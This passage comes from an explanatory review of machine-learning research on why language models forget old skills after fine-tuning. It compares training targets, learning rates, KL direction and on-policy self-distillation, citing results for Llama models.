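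A close target doesn't always prevent forgetting, either. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the models themselves had written before training. With unlimited samples, this target is the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers.

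### The learning rate

Large updates could explain how a model forgets even when its target is close. In the distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The source of the text and the direction of KL had much less effect than the learning rate. But on each task all the students copied the same teacher, so the experiments don't compare nearby targets with distant ones.

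In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran some of the supervised experiments with lower learning rates and with smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same two passes through the data. For Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, where Chen and colleagues had found the most severe forgetting, one setting matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of other skills. On a tool-use task from a later study by Shenfeld's group, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model learned the new task less well, even with more passes.

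*RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs from dozens of settings, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the gap it found. Its supervised data may have pulled the models further than necessary.

In these results, the direction of KL clearly affects entropy and how well the student covers the teacher's answers when flexible models are trained for a limited time. Forgetting depends more on the target and on how far the updates move the model. Joshi and colleagues found that on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model on its own text with a copy that has seen the demonstration as the teacher, can also make the model lose old skills for a marginal gain if developers choose the settings by the new task alone.
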